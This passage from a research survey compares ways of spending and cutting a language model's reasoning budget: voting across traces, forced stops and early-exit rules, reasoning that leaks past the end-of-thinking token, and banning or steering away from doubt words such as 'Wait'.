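Ghosal and colleagues propose parallel thinking, which instead divides the token budget among several independent traces. The model answers the same question in each trace, and the software keeps the most common answer.

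With 16,000 tokens per GSM8K question, parallel thinking raised the smallest model's accuracy by 10.1 points over a single natural trace, to about 92%. Repeatedly adding "Wait" lowered it by 11.8 points. Zeng and colleagues also found that extra computation helped more when used for independent traces than for repeated revision. Right answers tended to come from shorter traces, so they improved the vote further by favouring those answers.

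GSM8K suits voting especially well because its natural traces are so short. At 385 tokens each, about 41 fit in a budget of 16,000 tokens, compared with about six on MATH500. On AIME, Aghajohari and colleagues measured natural traces of about 17,000 tokens for a model of the same size, so the average trace wouldn't fit in that budget.

The accuracy of a vote also differs from the accuracy of a single trace, which is the probability that one sampled answer is right. A large vote is right whenever the right answer is the most common one, even if it appears in a minority of traces. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and all its errors agree on one wrong answer. A vote among 41 independent traces would then be right about 90% of the time. If the model were right only 40% of the time and its errors still agreed, the vote would be right about 10% of the time. But if that weaker model's errors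 were scattered over many different answers, the vote would almost always be right.

The 22-point gap therefore combines the effect of forcing the model past its stopping point in one method with the effect of pooling many answers in the other. Pooling makes scattered errors matter much less, so it would probably have helped the extended traces too. Comparing a vote among extended traces with a vote among natural ones would show how much of the gap comes from the forcing. Whatever the cause, parallel thinking is still the better use of 16,000 tokens on GSM8K.

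Taking a vote among independent attempts isn't always the better choice. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) compared this method with successive attempts that built on earlier ones, using five open models and the same number of tokens for each method. The successive attempts did better in 43 of 45 comparisons. With six attempts on AIME 2025, Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with successive attempts and 30.0% with independent ones. But each attempt was limited to 4,096 tokens, which is little for an AIME problem. An independent attempt that reached the limit was lost, while a successive attempt could continue the unfinished work of the one before it. The result therefore shows the benefit of finishing a solution more than the benefit of reopening a finished one.

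Voting is also a poor substitute for thinking on tasks with many dependent steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on long step-by-step execution. When given as many tokens as written reasoning used, majority voting did only slightly better than answering without reasoning, and much worse than reasoning. If a model nearly always loses track when it doesn't write down intermediate results, the right answer will rarely be the most common one.

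## What happens when thinking is cut short

Developers cut a model's reasoning short to save tokens, and researchers do it to find out what the model would answer at that point. The research use assumes that the model had already reached the answer it is forced to give. But the interruption could itself produce that answer, either by making the model guess or by moving the rest of its reasoning into the visible response.

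### Three ways to end a trace

The simplest way to cut thinking short is to insert the end-of-thinking token and nothing else. The model can then begin its visible answer in any way, including with more reasoning.

Adding an answer cue leaves the model less freedom. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2025) compared the token alone with the token followed by a cue. For mathematics, the cue opened the box where models normally write a final result, and for programming it opened a code block.

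A worded stop message includes a reason for stopping. The *Qwen3 Technical Report*, on a family of open models from Alibaba, contains a widely copied kind of message. When thinking reaches the user's limit, the software inserts a sentence that begins "Considering the limited time by the user, I have to give the solution". The rest of the sentence is a commitment to answer directly from the thinking so far, and the end-of-thinking token follows. The message is in the first person, like the surrounding trace, and the reason given is the user's limited time, even if the user is in no hurry. *REChart* (2026), a study of chart editing, used a blunter version that opens with "Time is up."

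Qwen's *Quickstart*, a guide for developers, demonstrates the message with a thinking limit of 16 tokens. The trace breaks off mid-sentence, the message follows, and the model writes the short introduction to language models that the user requested. Qwen recommends limits above 1,024 tokens in practice.

Qwen trained its models on some examples with complete thinking traces and others with empty ones. Its technical report describes the ability to answer from unfinished thinking as a by-product of this training. In such training, the end-of-thinking token follows either a finished trace or an empty one, so it is unfamiliar halfway through a calculation. A sentence explaining the stop may make it less unfamiliar.

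Truncation is sometimes necessary. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes Qwen models with 4 billion parameters that never stopped thinking on some questions. Without a cap they scored close to zero, so the evaluators capped every trace at 32,000 tokens.

### What the stop message adds

Asking a model to hurry can change its answer even when the software doesn't stop its thinking. Wu and colleagues inserted requests to answer faster but let the model think for as long as before. Accuracy stayed about the same on easy tests. On AIME and programming problems, GPT-OSS and Qwen3 sometimes stopped thinking within a few tokens and gave a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues call this panic, and they count a case when the model stops after using less than 1% of its remaining context. Accuracy fell by up to 30%, and they attribute most of the loss to panic.

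The software had not cut off any thinking, so this loss came from the model's response to what the request said. Qwen's message also mentions limited time, but it always comes with the end-of-thinking token, so it is impossible to tell from ordinary use how much the wording matters. When the request arrived near the end of a trace, some models used more tokens responding to it than they would have needed to finish.

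The way thinking is prevented can change a model's accuracy. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) tested models on images and video with thinking switched off, and again with the prompt for thinking followed by an empty trace. For some models, including Gemma 4, the two prompts differ by a flag or a line that sets the reasoning effort. These models were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate with the empty trace. The amount of thinking can't explain the difference, because neither condition produced any thinking tokens.

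### Rules that decide when to stop

An early-exit rule monitors a model's reasoning trace and ends it when there is a sign that the model has reached its answer. The table describes three such rules. The settings for DEER and Dynasor come from the experiments in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (Koh, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which are described below.

| Rule | When it checks | What makes it stop |
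|---|---|---|
| DEER | At each "Wait" the model writes | The model gives a trial answer an average token probability above 95% |
| Dynasor | Every 256 tokens | Three trial answers in a row agree |
| ThinkBrake | At the end of each sentence | The end-of-thinking token is almost as probable as the likeliest other token |

To get a trial answer, the software adds an answer cue to a copy of the trace and lets the model write a few tokens. If the answer doesn't meet the rule's condition, the software discards it and the model continues the original trace.

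ThinkBrake doesn't request an answer at all. Song, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkBrake*, stop the trace when

log(p(top) / p(end)) ≤ τ

At the end of each sentence, ThinkBrake compares the probability of the end-of-thinking token with that of the likeliest other token, and stops the thinking if the natural log of their ratio is at most a threshold τ. For Qwen3 models τ is 0.1, so the other token can be at most 1.11 times as probable as the end-of-thinking token. For Phi-4-Reasoning τ is 2.5, which allows a ratio of about 12. The rule is provably equivalent to adding a fixed bonus to the end-of-thinking token's score at the end of each sentence. ThinkBrake therefore makes the model somewhat more likely to stop, but doesn't check whether the model has an answer.

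DEER and Dynasor check the model's answers and treat confidence or agreement as a sign that it has thought enough. *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex* (2024), which introduced Dynasor, assumes that high certainty means the answer has stabilised. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) found a weakness in this assumption, because Qwen3 models tend to be overconfident in their trial answers. It compared two variants of DEER on MATH-500. One stopped when confidence in the trial answer was high, and the other stopped when the model produced the end-of-thinking token right after the trial answer. The second variant was more accurate. A model can evidently assign a high probability to an answer the software makes it give, even when it would not yet end its thinking.

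Song and colleagues compared the rules on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model with 4 billion parameters. The bottom row shows a method that closes the trace immediately.

| Rule | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (natural length) | 95.1% | 95.3% | 76.2% | 64.1% |
| DEER | 95.1% | 94.4% | 60.0% | 68.2% |
| Dynasor | 95.2% | 87.2% | 53.3% | 62.6% |
| ThinkBrake | 94.8% | 96.6% | 62.8% | 62.6% |
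| Immediate stop | 92.6% | 56.4% | 3.3% | 50.0% |

On GSM8K, the model hardly needed to think, so stopping early barely lowered its accuracy. On AIME, all three rules lowered accuracy by at least 13 points. AIME has only 30 problems, but three drops this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Many answers that looked settled on the hard problems were not the ones the model would have reached if it had kept thinking. Qwen3-32B did better. Its average accuracy over six tests was 82.4% without a rule and 82.6% with ThinkBrake, though the rule saved only 8% of its thinking tokens.

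### Reasoning that continues after the stop

Inserting an end-of-thinking token may fail to end a model's reasoning, even at a well-chosen moment. Koh and colleagues tested the stopping rules DEER and Dynasor on four open models and five sets of mathematics and science questions. At the chosen point, they inserted the token and let the model write its answer. In some answers the model kept reasoning, often with more "Waits", until it produced its own end-of-thinking token and then answered properly. Koh and colleagues call this spurious termination. The table shows how often it occurred, averaged over the five question sets.

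| Model | DEER | Dynasor |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill, 1.5 billion parameters | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| R1-Distill, 14 billion parameters | 16.3% | 28.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% |

These are shares of all questions, including those on which the model stopped by itself. A second end-of-thinking token never appeared after a natural stop, but it appeared at an average rate of 45.6% among the QwQ-32B traces that DEER cut. The two 14-billion-parameter models differ so much that size can't be the only cause, and Koh and colleagues suggest that training also matters.

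The extra text looks like the reasoning the cut removed. For the larger R1-Distill model on MATH-500, spurious termination was rare when DEER had removed less than a fifth of the trace, but rose to about 40% when it had removed more than nine-tenths. On AIME, the same model wrote a median of 4,674 tokens and 22 "Waits" before its own end-of-thinking token, then 463 tokens and no "Wait" after it. Across 168 such cases, the continuation tended to be longer when DEER had removed more thinking, with a correlation of 0.67.

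### A test of attention

Koh and colleagues suspected that the model gave the inserted token too little attention. A model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens as it computes the next one. Attention gives each earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Koh and colleagues added a constant α to the inserted token's score in every layer while the model wrote its answer. This multiplies the token's weight relative to every other token's by e^α, which is about 55 for α = 4. For example, a token with 1% of the weight would have about 36% after adding α = 4.

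When Koh and colleagues used DEER and strengthened the inserted token with α = 4, spurious termination in the larger R1-Distill model fell from 16.3% to 3.8%, and the average answer shrank from 1,252 tokens to 667. Strengthening the token just before the inserted one made spurious termination more common, and strengthening one ten positions earlier gave no clear reduction. These results support their explanation for the R1-Distill model. In QwQ-32B, a smaller boost of α = 2 reduced the rate only from 33.9% to 28.0%. That model also produced a second end-of-thinking token in 60.3% of cases when they skipped thinking, so they think it had learned a habit of producing one.

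The larger R1-Distill model's average accuracy rose slightly under the boost, from 73.3% to 75.1%, but its accuracy fell on the questions where it had continued reasoning. On the 44 affected GSM8K questions, accuracy fell from 84.1% to 68.2% (37 right answers to 30). On the 99 affected MATH-500 questions, it fell from 91.9% to 79.8% (91 to 79).

Koh and colleagues attribute the loss to DEER cutting these traces too early, with the model making up for some of the missing reasoning in its answer until the boost suppressed the continuation. The boost does not seem to have damaged the model's answers in general, because accuracy rose on the questions where the model had not continued reasoning, from 91.5% to 93.7% on GSM8K and from 86.3% to 89.5% on MATH-500. A researcher who recorded only the final answers would have credited the truncated traces with reasoning that the model did after the cut.

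### Better stops, and hidden reasoning

A different ending to the trace can stop the reasoning without any change to attention. Koh and colleagues closed the larger R1-Distill model's DEER traces in several ways.

| How the trace ends | Spurious termination | Accuracy | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-thinking token alone | 16.3% | 73.3% | 1,252 tokens |
| Two end-of-thinking tokens | 4.4% | 73.3% | 761 tokens |
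| Sentence announcing the final answer, then the token | 0.1% | 74.6% | 444 tokens |
| Token, then an open answer box | 1.6% | 74.2% | 136 tokens |
| Token, with any further one blocked | 0% | 69.4% | 2,189 tokens |

Blocking further end-of-thinking tokens removed only the visible sign of the problem, and the model wrote longer answers and got fewer right. The announcement worked best at ending the reasoning, but a worded ending like this also signals to the model that it is time to answer. The bare token adds the least meaning, but the model may keep reasoning after it.

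The accuracies of the first four endings are too close to rank. Each accuracy is an unweighted average over five tests, so one AIME problem changes it by 0.7 points.

A model can keep reasoning in its answer without producing a second end-of-thinking token, so its reasoning may not have stopped even when the rate of spurious termination is low. Qwen3-14B never produced one when Koh and colleagues skipped its thinking, yet its answers averaged 2,903 tokens, compared with 822 after thinking of natural length. Wu and colleagues call this reasoning leakage. When they cut other models' thinking short on hard problems, the answers were sometimes ten times as long as usual.

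An open answer box shortened the mathematics answers but also made them less accurate. It had little effect on programming, because the models often continued their reasoning in comments inside the code. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters sometimes answered first and then wrote out its reasoning, which made the response longer but can't have influenced the answer.

### What a settled answer leaves out

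The clearest evidence on whether forced answers reveal a decision comes from a test that kept everything before the stop identical. Vitenko (2026) ran it as part of a study of steering, *VERS*, using Qwen3-1.7B. Nearly all of the 387 questions came from GSM8K, and many were ones the model usually failed. The software demanded an answer at each paragraph break and treated the answer as settled when four in a row agreed, typically after about 540 thinking tokens. The model then continued from that exact text in different ways, with two samples of each.

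| After the answer settled | Accuracy | Change from normal thinking (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Return the settled answer | 39.5% | −13.7 points (−17.8 to −9.6) |
| Close thinking and write an answer | 49.4% | −3.9 points (−7.3 to −0.5) |
| Keep thinking normally | 53.2% | – |

Normal thinking must have corrected at least 22% of the wrong settled answers to gain 13.7 points, and more if it also made some right ones wrong. Four matching answers were therefore poor evidence that the model had finished. Successive trial answers share most of their text, so they can repeat the same premature guess.

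Neither returning the settled answer nor closing the trace adds thinking tokens, yet their accuracies differ by about 10 points. The two intervals don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The obvious difference between the methods is that a model can still write out a solution after its thinking is closed, but not when it must give a boxed answer immediately. If this explains the gap, most of the 13.7 points lost by returning the settled answer came from preventing the model from writing out a solution, and only 3.9 came from ending its thinking.

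The cue may also have produced some answers that the model would not otherwise have given. If the cue comes just after the model has worked out the cost of one item, the model may give that cost instead of the total. Boppana and colleagues raised a similar possibility when their forced answers grew less accurate late in the trace. Limiting how much the model can write after its thinking is closed would help separate this effect from the benefit of writing out a solution. Either way, the two endings gave different answers on the same text in at least a tenth of cases, so at least one of them must have influenced the answer rather than only revealing one the model already held.

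Stopping the thinking early lowered accuracy most on questions where the model had settled on a wrong answer, by 7.1 points compared with normal thinking (95% interval 2.3 to 11.8). The model corrected some of these errors when it wrote out a solution, and more when it kept thinking. Vitenko's result comes from one small model, and the choice of hard questions left more errors to correct than an ordinary test would.

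### Models told not to think

The most extreme way to cut thinking short is to force an answer before any thinking. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, studied how well six models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, follow requests to answer without reasoning. They turned thinking off (or down to its minimum for one model), then added stronger controls, such as telling the model to "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning" or starting its reply with "The answer is" and an open answer box.

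GPT-5.5 judged whether the visible text contained a step of inference rather than a restatement of the question or a stock phrase. Five human annotators agreed with its judgments in 98.8% of cases on average. The table shows how often visible reasoning appeared across all six models, and the average accuracy of the four models for which Lei and colleagues could write the start of the reply.

| Question type | Reasoning, thinking off | Reasoning, told to answer directly | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, reply begun with an answer box |
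|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2% | 0.1% | 83.9% | 74.7% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% | 77.7% | 59.9% |
| Open-ended mathematics | 99.7% | 62.0% | 83.8% | 32.8% |

On the open-ended questions, almost every response contained reasoning even with thinking off. The direct instruction removed some of it, and accuracy fell by about 15 points in the five models that allow thinking to be disabled completely. With the answer box, accuracy fell by 51 points. Formatting may explain part of that drop, because some models left the box empty or wrote their reasoning inside it. Others filled in an answer, explained it and then gave a different one a few lines later, but only the first box counted. Those corrections show that a model's forced answer can differ from what it concludes after explaining it.

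The question types in the table also differ in subject. To hold the subject fixed, Lei and colleagues rewrote the same numerical questions in three formats for Qwen3-32B, with thinking off. When the questions were multiple choice, 10.5% of responses contained only an answer, and accuracy was 77.8%. When the model had to say whether a proposed answer was correct, 62.5% contained only an answer, and accuracy was 78.9%. With no options and no proposed answer, no response contained only an answer, and accuracy was 52.6%. The accuracies aren't directly comparable, since a blind guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question. But the format alone changed how readily the model answered without other text, since it is easier to recognise a number than to produce one.

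### When a forced answer is a fair reading

A forced answer shows what the model would answer if it had to commit when its thinking is cut off. Vitenko's test shows how much this can differ from what the model would answer after writing out a solution, or after thinking for as long as it normally would. A forced answer fairly measures what the model believed at the cutoff only if the model has no room to compute a new answer before responding.

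Forced early answers come closest to showing what a model has already concluded when the question is multiple-choice, because the model can't work through more algebra in a single option letter. On MMLU-Redux, Boppana and colleagues' probe, which doesn't require the model to answer, independently supported this interpretation. On an open-ended problem, the model may have no answer until the cue makes it produce one. That answer can be a lucky guess, as in some of Caldarella and colleagues' cases, or an error that a few lines of written reasoning would have corrected.

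Researchers can reduce the remaining distortion by reading the model's answer at many points in one trace. *ThinkJev* (2026) samples a single trace and adds a stop sentence to copies of it at checkpoints such as 128, 256 and 512 tokens. Differences between checkpoints then can't come from random variation between separately sampled traces. They can still come from the stop sentence, which may affect a model more when it has barely started than when it has nearly finished. Researchers could test for this by repeating the process with a differently worded stop sentence and checking whether the answers to the same questions change.

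Closing the trace and letting the model answer at length measures how useful a partial trace is to someone who needs an answer soon. The model can keep reasoning in its answer for this purpose, but the answer's tokens should then be included in the total. Wu and colleagues point out that common plots of accuracy against thinking tokens leave them out, so a model can seem to have stopped reasoning early when it has only continued after the end-of-thinking token.

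## Removing doubt words and steering away from doubt

Researchers have also tried the reverse of adding "Wait". They let the model stop on its own, but block doubt words or change its activations so that it expresses less doubt. If doubt words lead to useful checks, the model should then make more mistakes. These experiments don't isolate the effect of the words' meaning either, because a model that expresses less doubt usually writes less, and less computation can also lower accuracy.

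### Banning the words

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, introduced NoWait, which bans words in three steps:

1. They ran QwQ-32B 32 times on the AIME problems from 2025, split the traces at blank lines and picked out the most frequent keywords. The resulting list has 17 entries, including "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "check", "but", "now" and "any".
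2. For each model they tested, they searched the vocabulary for every token that contains a listed word, such as "Wait" and "WAIT" for "wait". They removed accidental matches by hand, such as "Ohio" for "oh".
3. While the model writes, the software sets the score of every listed token to a large negative number, which makes its probability almost zero.

The table shows accuracy without and with the ban for models trained by reinforcement learning (RL) and for distilled models, which learned to reason from the outputs of a stronger model.

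| Model | Training | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Length on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | RL | 91.3% → 95.5% | 73.3% → 71.3% | 66.7% → 68.0% | −31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | RL | 90.0% → 96.0% | 70.0% → 69.3% | 59.3% → 62.7% | −23% |
| Qwen3-32B | RL | 97.5% → 96.7% | 81.3% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 64.4% | −14% |
| Qwen3-14B | Distilled | 96.3% → 95.5% | 78.7% → 73.3% | 78.0% → 61.3% | −18% |
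| Qwen3-8B | Distilled | 97.5% → 94.5% | 77.3% → 72.7% | 74.6% → 60.0% | −15% |
| Qwen3-4B | Distilled | 93.8% → 95.5% | 70.0% → 65.3% | 70.0% → 56.7% | −32% |
| Llama-Nemotron-Nano-8B | Distilled | 71.5% → 72.0% | 39.3% → 30.7% | 44.7% → 33.3% | −38% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distilled | 73.0% → 72.0% | 34.7% → 26.7% | 40.0% → 31.3% | −40% |

For the three RL models, the ban shortened the traces with little or no loss of accuracy on mathematics. Their accuracy on AIME changed by no more than about 3 points, which could easily be chance with 30 problems and about five runs. The gains on AMC 2023, an easier competition with 40 problems, may come partly from the scoring, which counted a trace as wrong if it reached 32,768 tokens. Shorter traces could therefore raise accuracy just by finishing before the limit.

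The ban lowered accuracy more on other subjects. Qwen3-32B fell from 69.2% to 63.1% on GPQA Diamond. Kimi-VL, an RL model that reasons about images, lost between 1.8 and 7.3 points on four tests while its responses shrank by 40% to 60%.

Doubt words still matter much less than thinking as a whole. When Wang and colleagues replaced QwQ-32B's thinking with a single sentence saying that it had finished thinking, its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 73.3% to 46.7%.

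### Why distilled models lost more

The distilled models lost at most 3 points on AMC 2023, but 5 to 9 on AIME 2024 and 9 to 17 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues conclude that these models copied the structure of their teacher's reasoning and need the words that connect its steps. This fits Kou and colleagues' finding that models learn "wait" mainly from traces in their training data.

The comparison within the Qwen3 family is weaker than it looks. Without the ban, the 32-billion-parameter model scored lower on AIME 2025 than all three smaller ones, including the 4-billion-parameter model. With the ban, scores rise with model size. The largest model's small loss may therefore come from an unusually low score without the ban. QwQ-32B also lost little accuracy, which supports the distinction, but both 32-billion-parameter models are larger than any of the distilled ones, so size could explain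 part of the gap.

A low token limit can hide how much accuracy a model loses when doubt words are banned. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, banned eight words and phrases in a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 44.0%, compared with 43.9% without the ban, and its responses were 30.6% shorter. But they capped responses at 8,192 tokens, and the model's ordinary responses to AIME problems averaged about 7,300, so many must have been cut off, and the ban let more of them finish. Even so, accuracy fell by about 1.6 points on four of the six tests. When Wang and colleagues allowed four times as many tokens, a ban lowered the AIME accuracy of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a larger model of the same family, by 8 to 9 points.

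Ding and colleagues also found a reason that banning a few words removes so much text. They inserted a "wait" into each of 100 responses that had none. Over the next 20 positions, the model's probability of writing "wait" rose about 100-fold. Preventing one doubt word therefore makes later ones less likely.

### What takes the place of a banned word

A model whose doubt words are blocked can express the same doubt in other words. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, blocked "Wait" in several reasoning models, which sometimes wrote "But wait" instead. In a test by Vitenko, a Qwen3 model that couldn't open a paragraph with an English doubt word switched to Chinese and wrote, in translation, "But let me check carefully once more". An automatic count of English doubt words would have missed this doubt.

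The same thing happens to ordinary words, because a ban blocks a word in all its uses. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the model answers a question about a video of a pendulum. With the ban, its English text contains the Chinese for "any" and "another" and the Spanish for "other". Its thinking shrank from 2,119 tokens to 445, and it still answered that the pendulum's energy stays the same. But the shorter trace only describes the video and contains no argument for that answer, whereas in the longer one the model had considered conservation of energy.

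A model can also check its work without using doubt words. On an algebra problem, Qwen3-32B still substituted its solution into both equations when the words were banned. Without the ban, it had derived essentially the same result five times. The ban thus reduces repetition as well as doubt, and a small change in accuracy doesn't show that checking is useless.

### Steering the activations

Steering avoids some of these problems by acting on the model's activations instead of its vocabulary. Vitenko's method, VERS, uses one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description.

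Vitenko found 35 paragraph breaks in a single Qwen3-1.7B trace where the next paragraph opened with a doubt word. The description of the activation at each break ended with a prediction of the text to come, such as a question about a possible miscalculation. Vitenko replaced this with a prediction that the derivation would continue, then rebuilt the activation from each version of the description. The difference between the two rebuilt activations points away from doubt. Vitenko averaged the 35 differences and scaled the result to length 1 to get a single direction, N.

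When the model answers a new question, the software changes its activation h at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens:

h′ = h + α × |h| × N

Here |h| is the length of h, so with α = 1 the added vector is as long as the activation. The software steers at every such break, whether or not the model was about to express doubt.

Vitenko chose α and the 256-token delay using 400 development questions, nearly all from GSM8K. The model normally solved 55.8% of these questions. With the chosen settings, it used 48.8% fewer tokens and wrote 89% fewer paragraphs with a doubt word in the first sentence. Accuracy changed by −0.4 points (95% interval −3.4 to 2.7). This estimate is probably a little optimistic, because Vitenko picked the settings partly for their accuracy on these same questions.

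On the GSM8K questions in this control, steering in random directions of the same size left response length unchanged or increased it by up to 19%, with almost no effect on accuracy. The shortening therefore depends on the direction and not just on disturbing the model. A test of single edits links the direction to doubt more closely. When the model generated new continuations from just before a paragraph that had opened with "Wait", 96.5% of them began with doubt. One weak push towards continuing reduced this to 74.2%, while a random push of the same size reduced it only to 94.1%.

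### The cost on harder problems

Steering lowered accuracy on new questions, a loss that had not appeared on the development questions. On the full GSM8K test, it cut token use by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points (interval −1.4 to −0.2). On MATH500, it cut token use by 31.3% and lowered accuracy by about 3 points (−4.4 to −1.7). On 128 competition problems, half of which the model normally solved, it cut token use by only 14.1% and lowered accuracy by 7 points.

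MATH500 has a similar pattern that the average doesn't show. Accuracy didn't change on the easiest of its five difficulty levels but fell by 8.2 points on the hardest. Losing useful checks can have little effect on easy questions because, as in the two-state model, there are few errors to correct.

Larger models also scored lower on the competition problems. Vitenko fitted linear maps that transfer the direction to Qwen3 models with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters, and these models' scores fell by 3.2, 5.4 and 5.6 points, respectively.

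Vitenko also compared steering with a plain ban on eight doubt words, using Qwen3-1.7B and 400 other questions from the MATH test set. One version of the ban applied everywhere, and the other applied only where VERS steers, at the start of paragraphs after the first 256 tokens.

| Method | Tokens saved | Doubt paragraphs removed | Change in accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, α = 1 | 32.2% | 89.9% | −3.1 points (−4.6 to −1.7) |
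| Steering, α = 0.5 | 29.8% | 83.0% | −1.6 points (−3.0 to −0.3) |
| Ban at paragraph starts | 24.8% | 88.5% | −2.6 points (−4.0 to −1.3) |
| Ban everywhere | 30.5% | 99.1% | −5.1 points (−7.0 to −3.3) |

Banning the words everywhere lowered accuracy about twice as much as banning them only at the start of paragraphs. The wider ban also blocks "but" and "maybe" in the middle of sentences, where they may have nothing to do with rechecking an answer. Half-strength steering saved more tokens than the narrower ban, but its accuracy was only 1 point higher, which could be due to chance (interval −0.4 to 2.4). On the competition problems, the narrower ban lowered accuracy by 6.5 points and saved 12.6% of tokens, and full-strength steering had no clear advantage over it.

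### Less doubt or less thinking

Both methods reduce doubt and length together, so the lost accuracy could come from either reduction. Vitenko partly separated the two effects by building a second direction from the average difference between activations before ordinary paragraphs and those before "Wait". In a test on 150 questions, both directions removed about 90% of doubt paragraphs, but VERS shortened the median trace by 55% and the second direction shortened it by 27%, so VERS does more than remove doubt. The test was too small to show whether the extra shortening reduced accuracy, since the two estimated changes in accuracy were −4.7 and −2.7 points, with intervals more than 15 points wide.

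In *Reflection Steering*, Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026) raise a related problem, which is that directions built from such averages mix reflection with general reasoning and with length. When they removed the part of the direction that overlapped with general reasoning, steering still reduced reasoning tokens by 16.9% on average.

A simple request can also shorten responses without targeting doubt. Vitenko told the model to solve problems concisely and avoid repeating calculations, which reduced token use on GSM8K by 34.9% with no clear change in accuracy. On a set of 322 questions that included every one the model had sometimes failed, the request raised accuracy by 2.6 points, while steering left it about the same. Shorter reasoning therefore doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy, at least on these problems. To isolate the effect of removing doubt, researchers would have to compare steered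 and unsteered traces of equal length, but truncating the unsteered traces to match could itself change the results.

### Rare corrections that add up

Vitenko also measured how often doubt changes an answer. In 1,000 unsteered traces on MATH problems, the software forced the model to answer before each doubt paragraph and again up to four paragraphs later. Across 43,539 such passages, the answer went from wrong to right in 1.8% and from right to wrong in 1.2%. It stayed right in 41.4% and wrong in 55.6%.

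By these percentages, a single passage rarely helps, but an average trace contained about 44 of them. Across 1,000 traces, they produced 769 helpful flips and 520 harmful ones, a net gain of 249 right answers. This gain is large, but it probably overstates what doubt achieves. Early in a trace the model may not have worked out any answer yet, so some of these flips are ordinary progress that happened to follow a doubt word.

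More doubt did not produce more corrections. Vitenko made the model doubt more by reversing the steering direction, without inserting any text. At α = 0.25, doubt paragraphs rose from 28.7 to 53.2 per response and responses grew 35% longer, but accuracy changed by only −0.6 points (−3.5 to 2.3). At α = 1, more than half of the responses hit the token limit and accuracy fell by 5 points. The model seems to make most of the corrections it can with its usual amount of doubt.

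### Words that carry information

Qian and colleagues argue for keeping doubt words. They measured how much a model's activations at each token reveal about its activations for the correct answer, a quantity called mutual information. It stayed low for most of a trace but jumped at between 0.5% and 5% of tokens. At these peaks, the model's most likely next word was often "So", "Let", "Hmm" or "Wait".

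Blocking the words found at the peaks significantly lowered accuracy on mathematics, while blocking the same number of randomly chosen tokens made little difference. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a token chosen at random from a large vocabulary may hardly ever occur, in which case blocking it changes nothing. The result is also weak evidence about doubt in particular. Of the 15 words kept for a later experiment, only "Hmm", "Wait", "But" and "Maybe" suggest hesitation, and the others include "So", "First", "Then" and "Therefore". A model that can't write "So" or "Therefore" loses its usual ways of getting from one step to the next. This may be why blocking the peak words did more harm than NoWait did to QwQ-32B, although the two experiments also used different models.

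### Doubt at the right time

If some doubt is useful and most is not, its timing may matter more than its quantity. *CyclicReflex* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) raises and lowers the model's scores for words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively" in a repeating cycle. The adjustment climbs from zero to a maximum A, falls to −A and returns to zero, so the model alternates between being more likely to reconsider and more likely to carry on.

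The experiments covered three distilled models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on four mathematics tests. Accuracy rose in all 12 comparisons, by 2 to 11 points, while appending "Wait" as in s1 lowered it in 8 of them. The gains on AIME are only one to three problems each, so their consistency is more convincing than their size. The responses stayed about the same length, so extra computation can't explain the improvement. This is some of the better evidence that doubt words affect answers apart from their effect on length.

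Fan and colleagues also tested a constant penalty on the same words. They sorted one model's MATH500 answers into three groups by response length and number of doubt words. The penalty raised accuracy in the hardest group and lowered it in the other two, the opposite of what Vitenko found with steering. But they formed the groups from the model's unpenalised responses, so the hardest group, with only 21% right, probably included many responses that were wrong by chance. New responses to those questions would tend to be more accurate even without a penalty. Vitenko used difficulty levels fixed in advance, which avoids this bias.

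They tested self-correction more directly by taking 50 problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had got wrong, giving the model part or all of its own faulty reasoning, and having it answer again. It recovered more often with the cyclical adjustment than without it, and much less often with the constant penalty. In one case, the faulty reasoning said that the digits of 97 add up to 8. The unadjusted model kept the error, while the adjusted one checked the sum and corrected it. Doubt words appear to help most when there is a mistake to find, which is rare in tests full of easy questions.

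Useful checks are hard to predict. Vitenko trained a probe to predict from the activations whether one was about to begin. Given one paragraph break before a useful check and one other break, the probe would rank the first higher 84% of the time. But pausing the steering whenever the probe predicted a useful check preserved no more accuracy than pausing it at random, and saved fewer tokens. Useful checks followed only about 0.5% of paragraph breaks, so pausing on the probe's predictions still allowed mostly redundant doubt.

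Waiting until the model repeats an answer may work better. *CALM* (2026) suppresses tokens only after the model has reached the same answer several times in a row. On four models it saved 18.6% to 25.0% of tokens, and accuracy was 0.1 to 1.5 points higher than with full traces. Models can also learn some of this timing. Ding and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on its own responses, half generated with doubt words banned and half without the ban, and rewarded correct answers. The trained model, which could still use doubt words, scored 47.9% on average with 15.4% fewer tokens, compared with 46.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 44.0% under the complete ban.

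## Effects on confidence, factual claims and stated preferences

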